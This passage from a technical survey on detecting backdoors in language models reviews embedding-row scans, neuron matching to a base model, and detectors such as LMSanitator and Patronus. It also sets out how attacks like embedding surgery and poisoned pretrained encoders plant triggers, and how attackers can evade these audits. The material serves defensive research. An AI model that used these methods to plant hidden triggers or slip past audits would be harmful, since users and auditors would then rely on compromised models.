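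Using fewer channels or reading one matrix at a time would reduce the total. But a single MLP matrix in a typical model of this size has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or 45 million, and processing it would take more than 100 GB. The auditor would also have to repeat the work many times for every labelled model in the training set. A LoRA adapter is much more manageable. At rank 8, with changes to the query and value matrices of 32 layers, it contains about 4.2 million numbers.

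### Equivariant networks for transformers and adapters

Neural functionals, developed outside trojan detection, are networks that take another network's weights as input. Their layers are usually equivariant, so reordering the input weights reorders the output in the same way. Only the last step is invariant and gives the same answer for every ordering. According to *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024), earlier designs handled only simple MLPs and convolutional networks. Its algorithm automatically constructs equivariant layers for any architecture, given which tensor dimensions must be reordered together. The main experiments used such networks as learned optimisers, which read a model's weights and gradients and choose the next training step.

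*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) proves that permutation-invariant weight-space networks can approximate any continuous property of the function that an MLP computes, as long as the MLP's weights stay within a bounded region. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could train such a network from a few dozen labelled models.

Tran, Vo and colleagues built a neural functional for transformers that respects the symmetries created by reordering heads and MLP neurons and by the matrices M and N. Its invariant layer cannot use W_Q or W_K separately, because M could multiply either by any factor, so it uses the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. These products take a lot of computation in a large model. With a width of 4,096 and 128-dimensional heads, W_Q and W_K together have about a million entries per head, while their product has 16.8 million.

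The products also describe rotary models poorly. Attention scores in these models depend on W_Q R W_Kᵀ for every rotation R, so two heads with the same W_Q W_Kᵀ can behave differently. A detector that relied only on the products would treat such heads as identical.

To test their network, Tran, Vo and colleagues trained more than 125,000 small transformers, each with two blocks of two heads. About half classified handwritten digits and the rest sorted news articles by topic. The network had to rank the transformers by test accuracy from their weights alone. It was scored by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It reached 0.905 on the digit models and 0.910 on the news models, against 0.881 and 0.879 for the best alternatives. On the news models, the best alternative was an ordinary MLP that ignored the symmetries. A τ of 0.910 means about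 95.5% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.879 means about 94%. With tens of thousands of training examples, respecting the symmetries brought only a modest gain.

The gain was much larger for adapters. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, trained about 6,000 adapters for image generators and 2,000 for Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared several ways of feeding the factors B and A to a classifier. Their own design, GL-net, multiplies B by a learned matrix Φ with about 32 rows and A by a learned matrix Ψᵀ with as many columns. It then multiplies the results, and R disappears:

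(ΦBR)(R⁻¹AΨᵀ) = ΦBAΨᵀ = Φ ΔW Ψᵀ

GL-net can have more layers, but one such step was often enough. In that case it amounts to a learned 32 × 32 summary of the weight difference, followed by an MLP. The results on held-out adapters were as follows, where R² is the share of the variation between adapters that the prediction explains:

| Input to the classifier | Features of the person in the training images (accuracy) | Adapter's score on science questions (R²) | Which data sources the adapter learned from (accuracy) |
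|---|---|---|---|
| B and A as they are | 72.4% | 0.11 | 51.6% |
| Singular values of BA | 77.3% | 0.98 | 55.1% |
| BA multiplied out | 89.1% | 0.98 | 62.5% |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 0.99 | 60.5% |

Multiplying B by A removes the symmetry and performed about as well as GL-net. However, it uses more memory and ran out of memory on the largest models, while GL-net needed at most seconds per adapter even for models the size of GPT-3. Singular values also don't depend on R, but they lose information. For example, changing the sign of B reverses the adapter's change to the weights but leaves its singular values unchanged.

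None of these experiments included trojaned models, although Putterman and colleagues mention finding harmful fine-tunes as a possible use. The task closest to trojan detection, recognising which data an adapter learned from, was also the hardest. It is relevant because a backdoor usually comes from a small part of the training data. The best classifier answered 62.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly, even though 2,000 adapters were available and the data sources were ordinary parts of the training set that no attacker had tried to hide.

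### Does symmetry matter when suspects share a base?

Models that start from the same weights should keep their neurons in the same order, because swapping two neurons would mean moving each one's weights to the other's, and fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. Zhang and Goldstein give a related argument for continuous symmetries such as rotations. The loss doesn't change along a symmetry, which means its gradient has no component in that direction, so plain gradient descent with very small steps never moves the weights that way. The argument is not exact for AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, but Zhang and Goldstein could still match models to their origins after training on trillions more tokens.

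Huster and colleagues tested the practical effect by sorting the weights within each tensor, which removes all information about position. Besides TrojAI's models they used those of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose image classifiers all started from random weights. The table gives the AUC of their detector with and without sorting:

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
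|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Convolutional networks, digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNets, ten image classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNets, 100 image classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, round 14 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, round 16 | Random | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Vision transformers, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |
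| ResNets, round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MobileNets, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Question answering, round 15 | Pretrained | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Sorting never helped with the fine-tuned models and sometimes hurt detection badly. For models that started from random weights, sorting often turned a detector that did no better than chance into one that worked. The 400 small image classifiers that Huster and colleagues trained follow the same pattern. On a kind of trigger missing from the training models, the sorted detector did well, while the unsorted one scored only 0.45 to 0.63. But sorting was not necessary for every model that started from random weights, since the unsorted detector worked on the reinforcement-learning agents and one set of ResNets.

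How much sorting hurts detection on fine-tuned models also depends on the rest of the procedure. On round 11, sorted and unsorted detectors both scored 0.99 on the official leaderboard, despite the gaps in the table for single architectures. On round 15, sorting lowered the AUC much less when the detector divided all of a model's weights by one standard deviation instead of treating each tensor separately, and the AUC was then 0.95. This is probably because a single divisor preserves how much each tensor changed relative to the others, and sorting does not remove that information. When the detector did not subtract the pretrained model, it scored 0.91 with sorting and about the same without. Position seems to be most informative after the detector subtracts the pretrained model.

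These results all concern models whose neurons are still in the order training produced. An attacker can rearrange them afterwards with almost no effort. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a trojaned model in which permuting and rescaling the hidden units left the model's function exactly unchanged but turned the weight difference into noise.

### Matching neurons back to the base

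An auditor who has the base model can undo such a rearrangement instead of using a detector that ignores order. For the MLP, the auditor compares each neuron of the suspect model with each neuron of the base model and finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. This is the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For 11,008 neurons, that is about 1.3 trillion steps per layer, which one machine can handle.

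The pairing should be easy to find after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed each neuron's reading weights by about 1% of their length, the cosine similarity between a neuron and its original (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) would be about 0.9999. For two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers, its magnitude is typically around 0.016. Rescaling by a positive factor does not affect the cosine, and the auditor can recover the factor by comparing lengths. Once the neurons are back in order, subtracting the base gives a meaningful difference again.

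When the residual stream may have been reordered, Zhang and Goldstein start with the token embeddings instead. Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to a known token, so the rows of the suspect and base models already correspond and only the columns can have been reordered. Their method computes in closed form the orthogonal matrix that best maps the base's embeddings onto the suspect's, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the nearest permutation. It repeats the procedure on the other matrices. They designed the method to establish whether one language model derives from another, and it made no errors on a benchmark for that task. They did not apply it to trojans, and they say that some combinations of changes might still escape it.

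Within attention heads, the auditor can avoid matching by subtracting the base's W_V W_O from the suspect's, because N cancels in both products. Query and key matrices take more care in rotary models, but only two numbers per pair of coordinates are unknown. Zhang and Goldstein report that almost no real models, and none in their benchmark, had been changed this way inside the heads, though an attacker could easily do it. *SELF* (2025), which presents another method for tracing a model's origin, reports that permuting the query and key weights of a language model changed its output scores by less than 0.0001.

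Matching neurons works much less well when the models don't share a base. Huster and colleagues tried aligning models with one another before classifying them, but this did not reliably beat simple sorting. Two networks that started from different random weights may have divided up the task differently, rather than learned the same neurons in a different order, and then no pairing of neurons makes their weights comparable.

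## Trigger words in the token embedding matrix

Each row of the token embedding matrix belongs to a known token, so the rows need no matching. An auditor who finds an unusual change in a row therefore has both a candidate trigger and a reason to distrust the model. Two early attacks on BERT, a pretrained encoder that Google released in 2018, show that a single row can hold an entire backdoor.

### A backdoor in one row

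Fine-tuning a classifier changes a token's row only if the token appears in the training text, because otherwise the row has no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used this in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* to plant backdoors that survive the victim's later fine-tuning. Their triggers were five rare letter strings, such as "cf" and "mn". A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor so often that the victim would notice, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor.

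The attack includes a step called embedding surgery. The attacker picks ten words strongly associated with the target label (for positive reviews, words like "great" and "amazing"), averages their embedding vectors, and writes the average into the embedding matrix row for the trigger word "cf". The model then treats "cf" much like a blend of those words. When this replacement was the only change, the trigger made the model classify 30% to 39% of negative reviews as positive, even after the victim had fine-tuned it with a high learning rate. A clean model misclassified about 6%. When the attacker also trained the other weights, the share rose to between 50% and 63%, and it reached 100% when the victim used a lower learning rate.

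Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that a backdoor can be planted by changing only the trigger word's row of the embedding matrix. They inserted the trigger into many sentences, gave every sentence the target label, and ran gradient descent on that row. In the BERT model they used, the row holds 768 of about 110 million parameters. The model's output on any text without the trigger word stays exactly the same.

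On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, this attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs and left clean accuracy unchanged at 92.55%. The attacker can train the row on Wikipedia sentences instead of reviews, which gave a success rate of at least 98.6% on all three sentiment datasets. When the row was trained on reviews, the backdoor still succeeded on more than 98% of triggered inputs after clean fine-tuning on SST-2 or on IMDb, a set of longer movie reviews. Yang and colleagues also put five triggers into one five-label classifier, one for each label, and nearly all of them worked every time.

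### Ranking rows by how far they moved

A row that an attacker has rewritten should lie far from its position in the base model. But rows of common words also move a long way, since fine-tuning updates them often. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, correct for this with a method they call embedding purification, or E-PUR. It gives word i the score

s_i = ‖δ_i‖ / log(max(f_i, 20))

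where δ_i is the word's row in the suspect model minus its row in the base, ‖δ_i‖ is the length of that difference, and f_i is how often the word occurs in a large body of ordinary text.

The logarithm comes from treating fine-tuning as a random walk. Earlier work on neural network training suggested that weights drift from their starting point by a distance that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A row takes a step each time its word appears, so after n appearances it should have moved a distance roughly proportional to log n. If the training text uses words about as often as ordinary text does, dividing by log f_i gives most words similar scores. The trigger is an exception because the attacker inserted it far more often than it would normally occur.

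Take three words with invented numbers, using natural logarithms:

| Word | Occurrences in ordinary text | Distance moved | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" (trigger) | 10 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| "zither" (rare, innocent) | 2 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| "film" (common) | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 13.8 | 0.07 |

"cf" has the highest score by a wide margin, although "film" has the largest distance. The minimum count of 20 keeps rare words like "zither" from scoring too high. Without it, the divisor for "zither" would be log 2, or 0.69, and its score would be 0.14, twice that of "film". A word that occurred only once would have a divisor of zero.

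In a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on SST-2, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1. The random-walk account predicts a gap of about this size. Half of their training examples contained the trigger, and training ran for 5,000 steps of eight examples, so the model saw the trigger about 20,000 times. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9, and dividing by 3.0 gives 3.3, compared with about 1 or less for an ordinary word. A trigger that needed only 100 appearances would get 1.5, which is much easier to miss.

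Yang and colleagues rescale the trigger's row to its original length after every training step to make the attack harder to notice. An auditor who checks only the lengths of the suspect model's rows would miss the change, but E-PUR can still detect it because it measures each row's distance from the same row in the base model. A row that turns by 60 degrees without changing length has moved a distance equal to its length.

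The separation between 0.4353 and 0.1 comes from one trigger word in one model. Zhang and colleagues did not use the score to decide whether a model was trojaned. They reset the rows of the 200 highest-scoring words to the base model's values, however high or low the scores were, so the same procedure would also reset 200 words in a clean model. Using the score to detect trojaned models would need a threshold, and choosing one requires scores from clean fine-tunes.

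The clean fine-tunes would also have to include some with unusual vocabulary. On the random-walk account, a row's movement depends on how often its word appears, not on the answer that follows it. A control model fine-tuned on prompts that contain the trigger but have normal answers should therefore score nearly as high as a model poisoned through its training data. A clean classifier trained on medical notes might also score nearly as high, because drug names are far more common there than in ordinary text.

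### What resetting the rows removed

Experiments with E-PUR show that how much of a backdoor is stored in the embedding rows depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues first combined E-PUR with fine-pruning, an existing defence that sets some of the weights to zero and then retrains the model on a little clean data, in this case 64 sentences. Fine-pruning alone left the attack success rate at 100% for all seven attacks they tried on SST-2. Adding E-PUR cut the rate to about 11% on average for the three attacks that write directly into the trigger's row. The rate stayed at 100% for the other four, in which the attacker had trained all the weights on poisoned text, using either a word or a whole sentence as the trigger.

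This makes sense because in those four attacks the later layers had learned to respond to the trigger. A rare word's original row still differs from every other row, so the later layers can recognise the word after the reset. The trigger may still stand out in a ranking because its row changed during training, but that change is then only a sign of the backdoor, and undoing it leaves the backdoor working.

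Fine-mixing, the main method in the same work, also restores the rest of the model. It keeps a random share of the suspect model's weights (10% to 30% on SST-2), takes the others from the base model, and fine-tunes the mixture on the same 64 sentences. Together with E-PUR, it reduced the average attack success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 16.6% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points, to 89.5%. A clean model misclassifies about 9% of triggered inputs. E-PUR helped most against the attack by Yang and colleagues, where it lowered the rate from 45% with mixing alone to 14%. Against embedding surgery, adding it to mixing made no useful difference.

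Backdoors were harder to remove from classifiers that compare two sentences. In one case with 64 clean examples, 89% of triggered inputs still produced the payload. A follow-up, *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), estimates how poisoned each weight is to choose which ones to restore. Averaged over four datasets, two attacks and two models, the attack success rate was 23.6% after this method and 36.5% after Fine-mixing.

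### Backdoors that leave the rows alone

Scanning the rows of the embedding matrix for trigger words fails when fine-tuning freezes the matrix. Khilar froze it in every fine-tune and points out that the E-PUR signal is then exactly zero for every token. The backdoors still worked. Khilar's method instead extracts the trigger from the layers above the embeddings.

LoRA adapters usually leave the embedding matrix unchanged too. For example, an adapter that changes only the query and value matrices doesn't alter any embedding row, even if the owner merges it into the base model. An auditor who finds that every row matches the base model learns only that nobody trained the embeddings, which is also true of many clean models.

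An attacker can also leave the embeddings trainable but limit how much the backdoor relies on them. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attack, which heavily penalizes the trigger word's embedding during training to make E-PUR less effective. The trojaned models still produced the payload on every triggered input. After Fine-mixing with E-PUR, they did so on 22% of triggered SST-2 inputs, compared with 14% when the attack omitted the penalty.

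A trigger phrase spreads the signal over several rows, and its words may all be common. Zhang and colleagues used the trigger sentence "I watched this 3d movie" in their experiments, and nearly all of its words occur often in reviews. Each row changes for many reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and the rows don't encode word order. Some attacks use a sentence structure as the trigger, so the scan has no trigger word to rank. A topic trigger, such as any question about a certain country, also leaves no single word to rank, because dozens of ordinary words can bring up the topic.

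Common single words are harder to find than rare ones, even when their rows move. At a threshold of 0.1, a rare word is flagged once its row has moved by 0.30, but the row of a word with 100,000 occurrences would have to move by 1.15. However, common words make poor triggers for the reasons that Kurita and colleagues give. A theoretical result that Khilar cites also implies that a backdoor reduces clean performance more when its trigger appears more often in clean data. Names are a compromise for an attacker. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers for positive sentiment. The model classified every negative review with a name inserted as positive, and its clean accuracy was 92%.

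An auditor who is willing to run the model can look for single-word triggers in a classifier without using the embeddings. Kurita and colleagues and Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each vocabulary word into a small set of clean sentences and counting how many change to one label. A rare word that changes nearly all of them is probably a trigger. In the tests by Kurita and colleagues, the triggers stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but not in a spam filter on which the attack worked only 58% of the time. The 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary are few enough to test individually, but a search for two-word triggers would involve about 930 million pairs, which is too many to test.

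### Glitch tokens and added tokens

Some embedding rows look odd even though nobody tampered with them. Glitch tokens, for example, are in a model's vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in its training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a smaller dataset before training, so a string that is frequent in that dataset can be missing from the training data. Prompts with glitch tokens can make a model produce garbled or invented text, which an auditor might easily mistake for a trojan's payload.

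In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) use a model's embeddings to find under-trained tokens. Their method depends on whether the model has tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix both embeds input tokens (W_E) and scores the next token (W_U). If the matrices are separate, an unseen token's row in W_E never receives a gradient. The row stays at its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, so a very small norm suggests an under-trained token.

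If the matrix is tied, row length is less reliable, because every row takes part in scoring the next token at every step. Training then pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction, since none of them is ever the right answer. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that are known to be unused, which gives a vector u, and compute for each row e the cosine distance

1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

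A small distance marks a likely glitch token. They then take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and give the model prompts that ask it to repeat each token. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% on all of these prompts, they count it as confirmed. Some of their results are:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tied embeddings | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 67 / 999 |
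| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 10 / 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 556 / 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | No | 2,450 / 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Yes | 3,161 / 5,117 |

An auditor who has only the suspect model and looks for unusual rows could therefore get hundreds or thousands of false alarms. If the input and output embedding matrices are separate, subtracting the base model's embeddings removes most of them, because the suspect inherited its short rows and fine-tuning doesn't change the rows of tokens missing from its text. In a tied model, fine-tuning moves those rows too, so the assumption that a row moves only when its word appears, which is reasonable for BERT classifiers, no longer holds. E-PUR also divides the movement of these rows by the smallest possible value, because it divides by the logarithm of token frequency. The auditor could measure how far known unused tokens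 moved and subtract that common drift, but Land and Bartolo studied finished models and did not test this.

Their results may also help with the frequencies that E-PUR needs. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the embedding measures tracked how often each token appeared in training, over ten orders of magnitude. An auditor without a suitable word count could perhaps estimate one from the base model's embeddings.

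Newly added tokens cause false alarms that subtracting the base model's embeddings cannot remove. Rakuten 7B, for example, has 48,000 tokens, 16,000 more than its base model, Mistral 7B. These extra tokens have no base row to subtract, and Land and Bartolo found that they formed a separate cluster. Some developers avoid this by reserving unused tokens in the base model for later fine-tuning. If a clean fine-tune then uses a reserved token to mark the start of each reply, that token will be absent from ordinary text, very common in the fine-tuning data and far from its starting position, like a trigger. An auditor can recognise a documented marker by its name, but an attacker could give a trigger a similar name.

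### Large models

Attacks that change only a few embedding rows also work on large generative models. Khilar describes TrojFM, which trains only the rows for the trigger's tokens in Llama 3 8B and succeeds on 93.5% to 98.3% of triggered inputs. Each row holds 4,096 of the model's roughly eight billion parameters, so the attack takes little compute and would barely change a statistic computed over a whole matrix.

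Comparing the embedding matrix with the base model's row by row should reveal such a backdoor immediately. If the attacker changed nothing else, every other row is identical to the base's, and the auditor needs neither word frequencies nor a threshold. If the attacker then fine-tunes the whole model on clean data, the other rows also change and the auditor has to rank them, but the trigger's row should still stand out if its tokens are rare.

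The attacker could try to limit the distance by choosing a glitch token as the trigger. A row that keeps its length can move at most twice that length, so a glitch token's row of length 0.05 could move at most 0.1, and E-PUR would score it at no more than 0.03. It is unclear whether such a short row can carry a backdoor, but many recent models rescale each vector before the first attention layer, so direction may matter more than length. The auditor can guard against this by also comparing each row's direction with its direction in the base.

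Backdoor Token Unlearning, which Khilar also describes, extends the idea of E-PUR. It looks for unusual embedding movement but needs the poisoned training data, so only whoever trains the model can use it. Someone who receives a finished model can still use the row comparison, which needs only the suspect model and a clean copy of its base.

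## Backdoors planted in pretrained encoders before any task

Comparing a suspect model with its base works only if the base is clean. An attacker can poison a pretrained encoder and publish it, so that everyone who downloads it starts from a trojaned model. The attacker doesn't know what tasks the encoder will be used for, so the trigger makes it produce a fixed internal representation rather than a particular label. Any classifier later trained on the encoder will give that representation some label, and so inherits the backdoor. Researchers call this a task-agnostic backdoor.

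"Task-agnostic" means something different for a detector than for a backdoor. TABDet is task-agnostic because it uses one meta-classifier for sentiment, named-entity and question-answering models, but each backdoor it looked for was specific to one task.

### From a fixed vector to a label

BERT and similar encoders add a special classification token to every text, and the final vector for that token, v, usually represents the whole text. To build a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer that turns v into scores for the labels, and then fine-tunes the model. Suppose a two-label classifier computes w · v + b and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero. If a trigger produces the same v whatever else the text contains, the prediction is also the same.

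*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called POR, short for predefined output representation. (This is not the group behind DBS.) The attacker makes two copies of a public encoder and freezes one as a reference. On clean text, the attacker trains the other copy to match the reference's output for every token. On text with a trigger, the attacker trains it to output a predefined vector for the classification token and to match the reference for all other tokens. The attack needs no labels, only 100,000 clean passages and 20,000 passages for each trigger.

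The attacker can't know in advance which label a vector will get, so POR plants several triggers with different vectors. One version divides the 768 numbers of BERT's output into three blocks and fills each block with all 1s or all −1s, which gives eight vectors in four opposite pairs. Opposite vectors tend to get different labels. For example, if w · v = 4 and b = 0.5, then v scores 4.5 and −v scores −3.5. On average, the eight triggers reached 95% of the labels in a four-label news task and 68% in a nine-label task. Sixteen triggers reached 82% in the nine-label task.

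*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduces NeuBA, which also ties triggers to fixed vectors. To keep the encoder working, the attacker continues its ordinary pretraining, in which the model predicts hidden words, instead of training it to match a reference copy. The BERT version uses six rare symbols as triggers, including "≈" and "⊗".

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) corrupts the task of guessing hidden words. When a trigger is present, the attacker replaces the correct answer with a random word. According to *UOR* (2023), this mainly damages the model's performance on triggered text and does not steer it towards a chosen label. UOR's own attack learns the vectors for its triggers during poisoning instead of fixing them by hand. Its training pulls together texts that share a trigger and separates texts with different triggers, so that the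 triggers are more likely to reach different labels.

### How much survives fine-tuning

On three two-label tasks (sentiment, toxicity and spam), NeuBA's attack success rate after fine-tuning was 92% to 100% for BERT and 97% to 100% for RoBERTa. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 93.2% for the trojaned BERT and 93.6% for a clean BERT. These success rates are the highest that any trigger achieved for each label across five fine-tuning runs. An attacker can make a similar selection by trying the planted triggers on the finished classifier until one gives the desired label, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes.

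Shen and colleagues compared NeuBA with their own attack, POR. The six triggers in NeuBA's published BERT model had an average success rate of 31%, although one reached 98.7%. POR's triggers averaged 78%.

POR's main measure is the number of times the attacker must insert a trigger to change the label. After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, nine rare words such as "serendipity" needed 2.4 insertions on average in Amazon reviews and 1.9 in tweets. Most triggers began to weaken when the fine-tuning set reached 128,000 examples, and the attack stopped working at 512,000. But most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues checked on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. After the first few epochs, more training on the same data had little effect. A higher learning rate sharply weakened NeuBA but could also reduce clean accuracy.

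The two attacks gave different results for common words. NeuBA's triggers worked much less well when they appeared in the fine-tuning data, with average success below 20% on the spam task. In POR, even "the" still worked as a trigger after appearing 40,124 times, and needed only 1.7 insertions on average. Words that mattered to the sentiment task weakened much more as triggers, with "great" needing 8.4 insertions and "bad" 14.8. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the words on which the task depends. Their encoder responds to "the" only when a text contains enough copies of it, so ordinary sentences don't set off the backdoor.

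Scanning embedding rows is also poorly suited to detecting POR. When Shen and colleagues put a clean BERT's token embeddings into a trojaned BERT, triggered texts still produced the planted vector, with a cosine similarity of 1.00 to the trojaned model's output. Putting trojaned embeddings into a clean encoder did not produce it, so the backdoor was in the layers above the embeddings.

### Why detectors for finished classifiers miss these backdoors

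PICCOLO and DBS need a target label to search for trigger words, and a pretrained encoder has none. An auditor can attach a classifier and then scan it, but the label a trigger produces depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same NeuBA encoder with different random seeds, the same trigger also led to different labels.

Attaching a classifier didn't help PICCOLO much. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) planted six POR backdoors in each of 12 encoders, trained a news classifier on each and ran PICCOLO 20 times per model. The search converged in only eight of 240 runs and never found a real trigger. Plots of the loss show low values in a small region surrounded by peaks, which may explain the failures. Wei and colleagues removed PICCOLO's word discriminativity analysis because it assumes a backdoor in the classifier's output layers. They did not test DBS,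 arguing that it would have the same difficulty, although its changing temperature is meant to help the search escape bad regions.

Poisoned encoders cause a different problem for weight classifiers. NIST's trojaned models started from clean public encoders and acquired their backdoors together with their tasks, so the difference between their final and starting weights contained both. When a developer fine-tunes a poisoned encoder on clean data, subtracting that encoder's weights from the finished model's leaves only the clean change. Subtracting the original encoder's weights, if the auditor has them, leaves the poisoning in the difference. But the attacker made that change by training the encoder towards a target vector on unlabelled text, and a meta-classifier trained on NIST's models has had no examples of this.

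An auditor could instead build a reference population of poisoned encoders. Wei and colleagues poisoned a RoBERTa-base model in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so poisoning 50 models would take less than a day. The auditor would also need clean encoders with similar extra training, or the meta-classifier might learn to detect that training rather than the backdoor.

### Searching for a constant representation

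A forced representation has two visible effects. The trigger moves a text's vector a long way, and it moves very different texts to almost the same place. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured both in BERT using cosine similarity:

| Texts compared | Clean encoder | Trojaned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Different texts, both with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
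| Different texts, both without it | 0.64 | 0.69 |

LMSanitator, the detector by Wei and colleagues, searches for an input that has both effects, without asking what label it produces. The auditor needs only the suspect encoder and about 2,000 clean sentences. The search has these steps:

1. Insert seven trainable vectors at a random position among a sentence's token embeddings. They don't have to correspond to real words, so gradient descent can adjust them freely. The encoder's weights stay frozen.
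2. Adjust the seven vectors to reduce the loss L = L_D + L_div + 0.5 L_P. The first term falls as the output moves away from the encoder's output for the same sentence without the inserted vectors. The second falls as the outputs for a batch of 32 sentences become more alike. The third rises if the output approaches an abnormal vector that the search has already found.
3. Start again from different values, up to 30 times. The loss is nearly flat in most places, so each attempt begins with a large learning rate and cuts it to a hundredth once the gradient becomes large.
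4. Discard any result whose inserted vectors contain values outside the range of the real embeddings, or whose outputs still differ too much from one sentence to another. If any result remains, call the encoder trojaned.

Without the last step, the search would flag clean encoders, because extreme inputs can also push their outputs far. Requiring all sentences' outputs to end up in the same place removes many of these false positives.

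Wei and colleagues ran 960 tests, half on clean models and half on trojaned ones. They used NeuBA, POR, a version of POR for named-entity tasks, and BToP, which plants a fixed vector at the position of a hidden word. LMSanitator gave the right answer in 92.8% of the tests. It caught 440 of 480 trojaned models and raised 29 false alarms in 480 tests on clean ones:

| Encoder | Trojaned models missed (of 120) | False alarms (of 120) |
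|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 27 | 8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0 | 13 |
| BERT-large | 8 | 8 |
| BERT-base | 5 | 0 |

The false positive rate of 6% is high for screening a repository where trojaned models are rare. The misses occur mostly in the larger encoders, where the search converges less often. In RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, about one attempt in 20 succeeded, and Wei and colleagues recommend more attempts for large models.

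The detector also needed some examples of backdoors, because Wei and colleagues set its thresholds and learning rates separately for each encoder using five models they had poisoned with BToP. The clean models were fine-tuned classifiers, while the attacks produced poisoned encoders, so the two groups differed in more than the backdoor. Fine-tuning may have made some clean models harder to recognize as clean, because it moves texts with the same label closer together.

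In a more realistic test, Wei and colleagues used LMSanitator to scan two NeuBA encoders that the attack's developers had published on Hugging Face. It found 11 of the 12 planted vectors with up to 1,000 attempts per model.

An attacker who knows how LMSanitator works can plant fewer vectors, which leaves its search fewer targets. With a single one-word trigger, detection fell to 77% for RoBERTa-large but stayed at 97% or above for the other three encoders. The attacker can also add a training penalty that spreads out the encoder's outputs for triggered texts, which would otherwise meet at one point. In RoBERTa-base with POR, a strong enough penalty lowered detection from 100% to 3%, but the finished classifier then misclassified only 41% of triggered texts, down from 99%. At a slightly weaker setting, LMSanitator detected half the models and triggers still changed 78% of predictions, but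 they produced the intended label only 38% of the time, so the attacker lost much of their control over the output.

### Searching for the trigger words

Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator for prompt-tuning, in which the developer freezes the encoder and trains only a small set of added parameters. Because the encoder doesn't change, the abnormal vectors LMSanitator finds remain valid in the finished system, and an operator can block inputs whose output resembles one of them. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's outputs, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a stored vector may then no longer match, even though the trigger word is the same.

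The detector Patronus therefore searches for words. It inserts eight candidate triggers into clean texts and scores them with a contrastive loss. The loss is low when texts with the same trigger have similar vectors and texts with different triggers, or no trigger, have dissimilar vectors. Patronus uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger's embedding to estimate which replacement token would lower the loss most. For words that the encoder splits into several tokens, it chooses from a list of 7,000 whole words to avoid assembling meaningless fragments. A candidate counts as a trigger only if the vectors of a text with and without it have a cosine similarity below 0.4, and the vectors of different texts containing it have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

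Patronus detected all but one of the 436 trojaned models that Zhao and colleagues built with NeuBA and two versions of POR. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean encoders, but a detector that wrongly flags 18% of clean encoders would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. Finding every trigger was harder than finding one, and after five rounds of search Patronus had recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of longer words.

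The attacks in both evaluations used words or short phrases as triggers and forced the encoder to output a fixed vector. Neither evaluation included BadPre, which trains the encoder to give random wrong answers and so may not produce one constant vector. A search for trigger words would also miss a trigger that is a writing style. Zhao and colleagues reply that imposing a style changes the text enough for an input check to detect it, but that is a different defence from inspecting the model.

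### When the public base is poisoned

Subtraction does not help when the public base is poisoned, but the auditor can still check the base file, compare the base with an independently trained model, or scan the base directly.

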